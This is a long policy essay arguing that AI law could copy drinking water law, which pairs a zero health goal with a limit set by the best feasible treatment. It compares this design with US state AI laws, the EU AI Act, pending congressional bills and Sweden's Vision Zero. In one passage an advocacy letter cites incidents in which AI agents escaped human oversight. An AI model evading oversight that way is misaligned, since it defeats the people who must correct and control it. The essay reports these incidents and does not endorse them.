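# Zero catastrophic-risk goals with best-available-safeguard obligations as a model for AI law

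## How does drinking water law pair a zero goal with a feasible limit?

The Safe Drinking Water Act is the main U.S. federal law on tap water quality. Congress passed it in 1974 and revised its central procedure in 1986 and 1996. For most contaminants it regulates under the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes an unenforceable health goal, often zero, and a limit that water suppliers must meet. EPA must set the limit as close to the goal as the best available treatment allows, taking cost into account.

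A law on advanced AI could copy drinking water law's pairing of a zero goal with a feasible limit. Its stated goal would be zero risk of catastrophe, and its enforceable rule would require AI developers to use the best safeguards shown to work. Whether such a law would help depends on how drinking water law works, which involves more than the goal and the limit.

### The health goal

Section 1412(b) of U.S. Congress' *Safe Drinking Water Act* (2023), compiled with amendments up to December 2022, sets out the procedure. Before anyone sets a goal, the EPA Administrator must find that a contaminant may harm health, and that it occurs or probably occurs in public water systems often enough and at high enough levels to matter. The Act defines a public water system as one with at least 15 connections or 25 regular users. The Administrator must also find that regulation offers "a meaningful opportunity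 for health risk reduction", which Congress left to the Administrator's sole judgment.

EPA's duty to set a maximum contaminant level goal begins only then. Congress requires the goal to be set at the level at which "no known or anticipated adverse effects on the health of persons occur", with "an adequate margin of safety". Cost is not a factor. EPA explains that its goals also ignore the limits of detection and treatment, so some are lower than any level a water system can reach. A supplier does not break the law by missing a goal.

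EPA sets a goal of zero for some contaminants by applying that definition, which doesn't mention zero. If a chemical may cause cancer and there is no dose below which EPA considers it safe, the goal is zero because no amount in the water satisfies the definition. If there is such a dose, EPA sets the goal at a safe level above zero. EPA also uses zero for microbes, since swallowing a single virus or bacterium may make a person ill. For most other chemicals, it bases the goal on an estimate of a harmless daily intake.

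EPA sets a zero goal for a carcinogen because no one has found an exposure known to be harmless, and without such a finding, zero is the only level with no anticipated harm. The goal does not imply that every trace of the substance will hurt someone.

### The feasible limit

The enforceable figure is the maximum contaminant level, here called the feasible limit. U.S. Congress required it to be "as close to the maximum contaminant level goal as is feasible", and defined a level as feasible if suppliers can reach it with the best technology, treatment techniques and other means that the Administrator finds available. The Administrator must have examined how well those means work "under field conditions and not solely under laboratory conditions", and must take cost into consideration.

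The word "best" in the definition makes limits stricter, because EPA doesn't base them on what the average utility has installed. Congress also set a minimum for synthetic organic chemicals. The statute treats granular activated carbon, a filter material, as feasible for removing them, and any method that EPA names as the best for those chemicals must work at least as well. The field-conditions test can make limits looser, because EPA can't base a limit on a process that removes everything in a laboratory column but clogs in a working plant.

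When EPA considers cost, it looks at what large water systems can afford. Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (2024) traces this approach to the history of the Act. In 1974 a House committee had in mind big metropolitan suppliers that start from fairly clean source water. Systems serving more than 10,000 people make up about 9 percent of community water systems but supply 83 percent of the people that community systems regularly serve. A "feasible" limit can therefore be hard for a small town to afford, and the Act has separate provisions to ease that burden, including lists of cheaper technologies for small suppliers.

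Testing also constrains the limit. The Congressional Research Service notes that EPA can set the limit at the goal only if a test can detect the contaminant at that level. No test can confirm a true zero, so when the goal is zero, the limit will almost always be higher. For contaminants that EPA regulates for effects other than cancer, the agency has generally set the limit equal to the goal. The gap between goal and limit, which an AI law would copy, occurs mainly with contaminants whose goal is zero.

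Lawyers would call the resulting limit a technology benchmark, which is a standard based on what the best existing methods achieve, without a finding that this level is safe. Water that just meets such a limit can still carry some risk, usually called residual risk.

EPA may depart from the feasible level where the treatment would raise the concentration of another contaminant or interfere with another required process. EPA's *SDWA Economic Analysis* notes that the agency may also do so where the benefits of the strictest feasible level don't justify its costs.

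Suppliers have considerable freedom in how they comply. EPA must list the technologies it considers feasible for meeting each limit, but Congress barred it from requiring any particular one. A utility can filter its water, blend it or change its source, as long as the water meets the limit. Enforcement applies to the limit rather than the goal. ELR's *Safe Drinking Water Act*, an outline of the statute, lists compliance orders, civil suits, injunctions and civil penalties, and any person may sue an alleged violator.

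### When nobody can measure the contaminant, and when the rule gets old

Section 1412(b) also lets EPA require a treatment technique, which is a process that suppliers must carry out, instead of setting a numeric limit. EPA may do this if the Administrator finds that it isn't economically or technologically feasible to measure the contaminant's level. Lead is the standard example. It mostly enters the water from pipes and plumbing after the water leaves the plant, so the lead rule relies mainly on corrosion control, according to the Congressional Research Service. EPA also uses treatment techniques for microbes in surface water, requiring disinfection and filtration.

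Under a numeric limit, the supplier chooses the method and is responsible for the result, whereas under a treatment technique it is responsible for carrying out the required method. The Administrator must still identify techniques that would prevent known or anticipated harm to health "to the extent feasible".

EPA must review each regulation at least every six years and revise it where appropriate. The U.S. Congress required every revised rule to maintain or increase the protection of health, so EPA can lower the limit toward the goal as treatment improves, but it can't use a revision to weaken protection if the political mood changes. This process makes an unreachable goal useful, because the goal stays fixed and each revision can move the limit closer to it.

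A new rule normally takes effect three years after EPA issues it, and suppliers that need to build something to comply may get up to two more years. If there is an urgent threat to public health, EPA may issue an interim rule before finishing the cost analysis, but it must complete the analysis within three years.

### A current pair: zero and four parts per trillion

PFOA and PFOS are two of the several thousand synthetic chemicals known as PFAS, which manufacturers have used since the 1940s in products that repel water and stains. Both break down very slowly and build up in the body. EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) cites studies that link exposure above certain levels to cancers, liver damage, weakened immunity and harm to fetuses and infants.

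In April 2024 EPA set a health goal of zero for both PFOA and PFOS, and a limit of 4.0 nanograms per liter (four parts per trillion) for each. A supplier whose water consistently contains 3 nanograms of PFOA per liter exceeds the goal but complies with the law. At 6 nanograms it would be in violation once the limit becomes enforceable, and would have to notify its customers within 30 days of learning of the violation. Community systems must also report detectable levels of both chemicals to their customers every year, so households whose water contains 3 nanograms will be told about it even though their supplier is within the limit.

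Both limits are law, but suppliers don't have to meet them until 26 April 2029. In May 2026 EPA proposed to let qualifying systems that request an extension wait until 26 April 2031. Comments closed on 20 July 2026, and EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) still lists the extension as a proposal, which would leave the limits unchanged. A companion proposal would withdraw the 2024 rules on several other PFAS. Utilities and industry groups have also challenged the 2024 rule in court. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard oral argument on 18 September 2026, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a tracker last updated that day, which lists no ruling.

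EPA bases the proposed two-year extension on construction time, the supply of trained operators, access to finance, and gaps in monitoring data. These reasons concern the means of compliance, not whether PFOA causes cancer at low doses, and the proposal leaves the goal at zero. Congress intended this separation between the health goal and what is feasible.

Under section 1412(b), EPA makes one judgment about health, without regard to cost, and a separate one about what suppliers can feasibly do. This helps EPA be honest about the risk. A regulator that could set only one number would be under pressure to call four parts per trillion safe, even though it knows of no safe level.

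The health goal and the enforceable limit aren't completely separate, and it would be a mistake to copy the model as though they were. Congress didn't create a free-standing list of zero goals, and EPA publishes the goal for a contaminant together with the enforceable rule. Before setting a goal supposedly based on health alone, the Administrator must judge whether regulating the contaminant offers a "meaningful opportunity" to reduce health risk. If the Administrator declines to regulate a substance, it gets no new goal under this procedure, however dangerous it may be.

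### The same pattern for AI

An AI law on this pattern needs three terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models; several US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and laws modeled on it define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes listed in the law. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of use, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers a developer produces in training, which a thief would need to run a copy).

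With those terms, a clause could read as follows. The wording is an illustration and comes from no bill or statute.

> *The goal of this Act is that no frontier model shall pose a catastrophic risk. Each developer of a frontier model shall bring that risk as close to zero as is feasible with the best safeguards that the agency finds, from their performance in actual use as well as in testing, to be available, taking cost into account.*

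The first sentence sets a zero goal. The second sets a best-available-safeguard duty, which requires developers to match the most effective safeguards that have a record of working and that they can afford. These roughly correspond to the water statute's zero goal and feasible limit.

| Part | Safe Drinking Water Act | Illustrative AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminant | A substance in the water, such as PFOA | Catastrophic risk from a frontier model |
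| Goal | No known or anticipated harm to health; zero for PFOA | No catastrophic risk |
| Limit | As close to the goal as feasible; 4.0 nanograms per liter for PFOA | As close to zero as feasible, with no figure |
| Treatment | Filtration, activated carbon, corrosion control | Safeguards |
| Water system | The supplier that delivers the water | The developer of the model |
| Agency | EPA | An agency that the law would have to name |

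The contaminant row fits least well. The U.S. Congress defined a contaminant as a physical, chemical, biological or radiological "substance or matter in water", which a technician can sample, whereas catastrophic risk is the chance of an event. The row could instead list a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a pathogen, which testers can at least probe for. But a goal of zero dangerous capability is much harsher than a goal of zero catastrophic risk, because it would rule out a capable model even if its safeguards were perfect.

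The two entries in the limit row also differ in a way the table doesn't show. The AI clause contains no number, so a developer could not show compliance by reporting a measurement. The clause is probably most similar to the treatment technique in water law.

AI developers also differ from water utilities because they create the hazard and choose when to release it. Utilities mostly clean up pollution that somebody else made, and a town can't do without water while its utility looks for a better filter. If anything, this difference is a reason to require more of developers than of utilities.

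### What could go wrong with the copy

Water regulators can measure what they regulate. Suppliers sample at each point where water enters the system, and for many contaminants toxicologists have at least a partial dose-response relation, meaning a measured link between exposure and the likelihood or severity of harm. Even the zero goal for a carcinogen depends on such evidence. Catastrophic AI risk has no obvious unit, and there is no large record of catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. The treatment technique only partly solves this problem. It relieves the agency of measuring the contaminant in every system, but the agency still needs grounds for thinking that one technique prevents more harm than another.

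Feasibility is also harder to judge for AI, for a related reason. EPA can test the water on both sides of a carbon filter in a working plant, but a safeguard against a rare disaster can't be tested this way. A misuse filter that has stopped every attempt so far may be very good, or may never have faced a competent attacker, and its "performance in actual use" looks the same in both cases. EPA can also compare methods across the tens of thousands of water systems the Act covers. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they design many of their own safeguards and hold much of the information on how well these work. An agency might therefore have to ask the firms it regulates what the best available safeguard is and what it would cost them.

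Growth may be the hardest of these problems, and the water statute offers the least guidance on it. Regulating a contaminant can take two decades. EPA listed PFOA and PFOS as candidates for regulation in 2009, decided in 2021 to regulate them, and issued the rule in 2024, with compliance due in 2029. Congress had tried to speed up the agency in 1986 by ordering rules for 83 contaminants within three years and for 25 more every three years after that. The Congressional Research Service recounts that utilities, state regulators and EPA itself complained that the quotas were set without regard to which contaminants were most dangerous. A 1993 outbreak of the parasitic disease cryptosporidiosis from Milwaukee's water supply strengthened the complaint, and Congress dropped the quotas in 1996.

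Water law can work at that pace because PFOA is the same molecule now as it was in 2009. Contamination can spread, but the dose that harms a person does not change, while treatment gets better and the six-year review can make the improvement mandatory. Frontier models change within months. Suppose that safeguards improve every year but capability improves faster. The residual risk would then rise even if every developer matched the best available safeguards and every agency review tightened the rule, because the duty depends on what safeguards are available and does not cap the risk.

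## How close do current AI laws and bills come to this design?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI, but none combines a goal of zero catastrophic risk with a duty to use the best available safeguards. Members of Congress are working on several bills, and neither the sponsors nor the reporters who have compared the bills mention this combination. Parts of the design do exist separately. The EU tells some companies to reduce risk as far as is technically feasible, and one House bill would have the government write binding safety standards.

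This section compares AI laws and bills with the drinking water model on four points: the goal lawmakers set, the standard safeguards must meet, who sets that standard, and what happens to a developer that falls short. Drinking water law has a health goal and a feasible limit set by EPA, and it enforces that limit through penalties or lawsuits.

### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

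California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk (AGORA's archived copy, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors.

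SB 53 lets each developer pick its own danger thresholds, choose the safeguards that go with them and judge whether those safeguards are adequate. The developer must also describe how it approaches "incorporating" national standards, international standards and industry best practices. This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to a technology benchmark, but it isn't very close, because a developer can comply by describing a half-hearted approach.

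A water law designed this way would let each utility choose and publish its own limit for PFOA, and would fine the utility only if it exceeded that limit. California's AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For the smallest company in the "large" class, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The design also discourages ambitious frameworks, because a developer that promises more has more commitments it could be fined for breaching.

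SB 53 does more on disclosure. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An agency would need records like these to compare safeguards across companies, and no state required them before SB 53.

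California's SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year. Unlike EPA, the developer can use a revision to weaken protection at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but SB 53 doesn't assign any state body to review whether the safeguards have kept up.

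In the findings at the front of SB 53, the legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency" and added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. But the penalty section covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and developers' failures to follow their own frameworks, so taking too little care doesn't by itself violate the law.

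New York and Illinois took the same approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Outside audits improve on self-reporting, but a compliance audit checks only whether a company kept its commitments, not whether those commitments were any good.

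New York came close to enacting a substantive standard. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer with the best available safeguards could still have broken the law if the remaining risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

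### Reasonable care and feasibility

California's "due care" and New York's "unreasonable risk" both come from negligence law, where the usual standard is reasonable care. "Reasonable care" and "as close as feasible" can lead to opposite conclusions about the same safeguard, even though both are easily read as requiring a good effort.

Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A party that skips a precaution is negligent if

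> B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. Most safeguards lower the probability without removing it, and for those P should be the reduction that the safeguard achieves.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitoring system costs a developer $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year, which is less than the system costs, so reasonable care doesn't require it. A feasibility standard probably does, because the system works, a company with billions in revenue can pay for it, and nobody has to show that the benefit exceeds the cost.

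Congress told the Labor Department to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust in textile mills, the Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that the department didn't have to weigh costs against benefits. Drinking water law is less strict because it lets EPA relax a limit on cost-benefit grounds. An AI law that copied the drinking water statute in full would therefore allow some cost-benefit balancing.

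For very large accidents, the two standards seem to converge. If the loss in the example is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the expected saving rises to $100 million, and reasonable care also requires the monitoring system. On this view, a duty of reasonable care would already put strong pressure on developers, and a feasibility rule would add little.

That argument depends on P, the amount by which the system lowers the chance of disaster. If the reduction is only 0.01 percentage points, the expected saving on a $10 billion loss is $1 million, and the developer may skip the system. Someone has to choose between 1 and 0.01 percentage points with no record of AI catastrophes to go on, and the developer's lawyers will likely argue for the lower figure. Under a feasibility standard, the parties argue about whether the safeguard works at all and whether the company can afford it. Those questions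 are hard, but answering them doesn't require estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

Reasonable care is sometimes stricter than a pure feasibility rule, because withholding a model counts as a precaution. If the best safeguards still left an enormous expected loss, a reasonable developer would not release the model, and New York's dropped ban would have made that a legal duty. Under a pure feasibility rule, the developer would comply by using those safeguards. Courts applying reasonable care can also require more than an industry's normal practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court found tugboats unseaworthy for lacking working radios, although few tug owners supplied them at the time.

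The standards also differ in timing. Courts mostly apply reasonable care after somebody has been hurt, when a jury reviews what the defendant did, while EPA announces a drinking-water limit before the water reaches anyone. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, a standard that a court first applies at trial is of limited use, except to the extent that fear of a trial changes what companies do beforehand.

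### The European Union's feasibility rule

Of these laws, the EU AI Act (2024) comes closest to the water statute's wording. Article 9(5) requires providers of "high-risk" systems to eliminate or reduce identified risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and to add controls for the risks they can't eliminate. The remaining risk must then be judged acceptable.

The EU AI Act sets a feasible limit with a backstop, meaning a second rule that applies when full compliance still leaves too much risk. In one respect it is stricter than drinking water law, because it requires what is "technically feasible" without mentioning cost. But it has no goal of zero risk. Article 1 promises "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, which does not commit anyone to keep reducing risk toward zero.

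Article 9(5) mostly doesn't apply to the systems of most concern for catastrophic risk. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam grading. Frontier models themselves fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers must test the models with methods that reflect the state of the art, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 has no equivalent of "as far as technically feasible", so the EU's risk-reduction rule is stricter for a program that sorts job applications than for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

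The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with Article 55. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. They also commit to specifying in advance what level of systemic risk they would accept, and to proceeding with a model only if they judge its risks to be within that level. The first commitment resembles a technology benchmark, and the second resembles a cap on residual risk. However, the company writes and applies the acceptance criteria itself, supervised by the European Commission's AI Office, whereas the water statute gives that job to EPA.

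The EU's maximum penalties are far larger than California's. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

### Congress and the question of who writes the standard

In late 2026, the debate in Washington has been mainly about who should write the rules for AI. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders, signed with groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen (ARI 2026). The signatories wanted any federal framework to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They cited incidents over the summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight. The letter doesn't propose how strict the standards should be.

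In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill whose long title gives its purpose as "Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence". Large developers would publish frameworks much as they do in California, and outside auditors would check each year whether the developers had followed them. The few largest developers would face additional requirements. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an Amuse on X newsletter commentary on the July text, describes a top tier for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether following these companies' frameworks would be enough to keep catastrophic risk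 at an "acceptable level".

This fixes the main weakness of the state laws, because somebody other than the developer would judge both the framework and compliance with it. Much depends on what "acceptable" means. The bill grew out of a longer draft from June, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that draft defined. The July bill allowed civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

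Three bills were under consideration by early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison for the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that all three include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of model evaluations, and power to block dangerous models, but that the bills differ on standards.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of three bills and would create no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent verification organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government-set safety standards. Hashim and his co-authors call it the strongest of the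 three.

Of these, the SAFE AI Act most resembles the enforceable half of drinking water law, because a public agency would write a standard that developers would have to meet. The sponsors' 19 November release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), outlines civil penalties for violations and emergency powers over dangerous models.

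Neither the release nor the Transformer comparison mentions an instruction about how strict the standards must be. Such an instruction distinguishes the water statute. Congress told EPA how close to the health goal a limit must come, so a utility or an environmental group can sue EPA, arguing that it got the limit wrong. If Congress tells an agency only to set safety standards for AI, a new administration can replace demanding standards with weak ones, and a judge would have less legal basis for ruling against either administration.

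The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a developer must pay for harm no matter how careful it was, it has a financial reason to buy every safeguard that costs less than the losses it prevents. This is the Hand formula again, except that the company does the calculation instead of a jury. The incentive breaks down for the worst accidents because a company can't pay more than it has, so losses beyond the point of bankruptcy add no further deterrence.

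Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would start 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and his co-authors consider the Act's biggest problem. Water suppliers normally get twice as long to meet a new limit, but frontier models change much faster than contaminants do.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, had been showing to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would require developers to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and undergo regular review by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, and only through a federal judge.

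Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53. If he has read it correctly, it would leave out both halves of the water design and the six-year review, since only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, but he too thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

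Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said that the company would revise the language on state laws. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. Unlike a technology benchmark, such a threshold is a risk-based standard, which sets a level of safety and requires the company to reach it.

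Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also prefers risk-based standards. Under her October framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write these standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and auditors would check that developers met them before release.

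Other senators had been negotiating a bipartisan bill. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected it as early as mid-September. WLRN names John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz among the lawmakers behind a revived AI safety bill. The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. If the negotiators settle on a duty of care, they will be choosing the balancing test over feasibility, and the difficulty about P described above will apply.

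| Law or proposal | Standard for safeguards | Who sets it | Consequence of a breach | Part of the water design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer's own framework | Developer | Fines: up to $1 million in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | Public reporting only |
| Illinois SB 315 | As above, with compliance audits from 2028 | Developer | An auditor can expose it | Public reporting only |
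| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | Risk reduced as far as technically feasible, and the remainder acceptable | EU law, applied by the provider | Fines up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Feasible limit and a backstop |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Mitigation to a level judged acceptable | Developer, supervised by the AI Office | Fines up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Traces of a feasible limit |
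| FRONTIER Act | July text: risk held to an "acceptable level" | Developer, judged by licensed verifiers | Civil or criminal penalties in the July text | Neither half |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Commerce regulator, using outside verifiers | No approval, no release | A public regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards | Commerce regulator | Civil penalties and liability | Enforceable half, with no known feasibility rule |
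| Anthropic's October draft | Testing and published safety plans | Developer | A court may halt a model in extreme cases | Neither half |

### One line or two

None of the instruments in the table has a zero goal, and most of those that go beyond disclosure set a single threshold for tolerable risk. New York's first version used "unreasonable" risk, while the EU Code and the July FRONTIER Act use "acceptable" risk. A single threshold has a practical advantage over water law's pairing of a zero goal with a best-available-safeguard obligation, because it can require a developer to stop if a model's risk is unacceptable, however good its safeguards are.

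It also has two drawbacks. First, a developer that has reached the acceptable level has no legal reason to reduce risk further, even if a cheap new safeguard would cut the remaining risk in half. Second, whoever sets that level has to settle together two questions that EPA answers separately: how much risk the public should bear, and how much safety developers can achieve. A verifier that a developer pays, and that knows what the developer can achieve, will be tempted to find that level acceptable.

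At the opposite extreme, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligence". WLRN quotes a summary that defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans. A ban makes the goal of zero risk binding by forbidding the hazard itself. EPA can be candid about the danger of PFOA partly because its goal of zero doesn't shut down any utility. If lawmakers made a zero goal enforceable, they would be under pressure to define the danger narrowly so that existing products stayed legal.

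The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed bill, would prescribe one safeguard. It would have the Homeland Security Department require covered companies to keep a working means of shutting their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even the lower daily maximum exceeds California's maximum for a single violation.

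### What may change in 2027

California may adopt government-written standards before Congress does. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts he had convened by executive order. According to Random Lengths News, a California newspaper, the group proposed that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, and that developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Adopting the proposal would reverse the central choice in SB 53. But a baseline could still require much less than the best developer already does. To resemble the water limit, it would have to rise whenever someone showed that a better safeguard works.

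A stricter California law would now have a better chance of surviving federal action. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency and audits. Trahan's November revision would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would also leave stronger state laws in place.

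Any federal bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump, who has dismissed calls for AI regulation, can still veto bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier AI safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

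## What would a legal goal of zero catastrophic risk mean?

A legislature that wrote "zero catastrophic risk" into a law could mean at least three things, with very different effects on developers.

In the strictest sense, the goal would require the probability of a catastrophe to be zero. A developer could meet that standard only by not building any model capable enough to need regulating. Safeguards sometimes fail, thieves may copy a model's weights, and a model that does useful work in biology or computer security has some chance of helping somebody do serious harm.

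A goal of zero expected catastrophes over some period, such as ten years, sounds softer than zero risk but is literally the same requirement. The expected number is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Since there can't be fewer than zero catastrophes, the average is zero only if the chance of even one is zero. People who use the phrase loosely probably mean that the most likely number is zero, which permits a lot of risk. If each year brings an independent 1 percent chance of a catastrophe, there will probably be none in ten years, though the expected number is 0.1. Over a century, the expected number is 1, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. In its loose sense, then, the phrase sets a numeric limit without stating it, and a drafter who wants a numeric limit should state one.

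The remaining possibility is that the law accepts no level of catastrophic risk as permanently tolerable. A developer may release a model with whatever risk the best available safeguards leave, but neither the developer nor the agency may treat that level of risk as final. When a better safeguard appears, the agency has to consider requiring it. As in drinking water law, the goal of zero guides later revisions, so the agency still has work to do once a model exists.

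A clause such as "no frontier model shall pose a catastrophic risk" invites a court to read it as zero probability. An invented alternative makes the direction explicit:

> *No level of catastrophic risk from frontier models is acceptable as a permanent condition. The agency shall treat any risk that remains as a reason to seek better safeguards.*

### The case for a goal nobody can reach

A zero goal keeps cost out of the official statement of what is safe, so an agency can admit that a danger remains, as EPA does with PFOA. It also spares legislators from voting on the record for a number of deaths, which few would want to do. Any risk limit above zero means accepting some expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill. For example, a limit that allows a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people allows 0.1 expected deaths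 a year, or one per decade on average.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the deaths don't depend on whether anyone voted for them. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that companies already make such choices implicitly when they decide to develop or release a model. Under a zero goal, the agency would still make that choice when it judges which safeguards are feasible, but the number of deaths may be harder to see.

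The better argument for a goal of zero is that it requires the agency and the developer to explain, at each review, why the remaining risk isn't lower. If the law instead permits an "acceptable" risk, a critic has to show that the accepted level is too high.

### Sweden's zero for road deaths

Sweden has had a zero goal for its roads since autumn 1997, when parliament adopted Vision Zero by a large majority, according to *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, a history from Trafikverket, the national transport administration. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997) contains an English extract from the government memorandum behind the policy. The memorandum describes a future in which road traffic eventually kills or seriously injures no one, and states that such harm can "never be ethically acceptable". It treats zero as a direction, and says it is neither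 possible nor particularly meaningful to specify when Sweden would get there or at what cost.

Other forms of transport in Sweden were already at or near this goal. In the early 1990s, Swedish commercial airlines had no deaths per billion kilometers traveled and the state railways had 0.07, compared with 5.8 for car drivers. Belin and colleagues argued that designers of other transport had started from the premise that serious accidents must not happen, whereas road safety depended on drivers behaving sensibly.

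Vision Zero aims to prevent deaths and serious injuries, and it tolerates crashes that only damage vehicles. Its basic design parameter is the force a human body can take without death or serious injury, so the safer the road and the vehicle, the faster people may drive. The memorandum also changed who is responsible. Road users must follow the rules, but if they fail to through lack of knowledge, acceptance or ability, the system's designers have to take further steps. An AI law on this pattern wouldn't let a developer excuse a disaster by blaming a user who broke the terms of service.

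Cost still counted in decisions about individual measures, much as it does in water law. A legislative research report from the Connecticut General Assembly (2007) describes Vision Zero as rejecting cost-benefit analysis for setting road safety policy. Yet the 1997 memorandum valued preventing one death at 12.9 million kronor, a figure planners could use to compare investments, and did not settle how such calculations would fit with the new goal.

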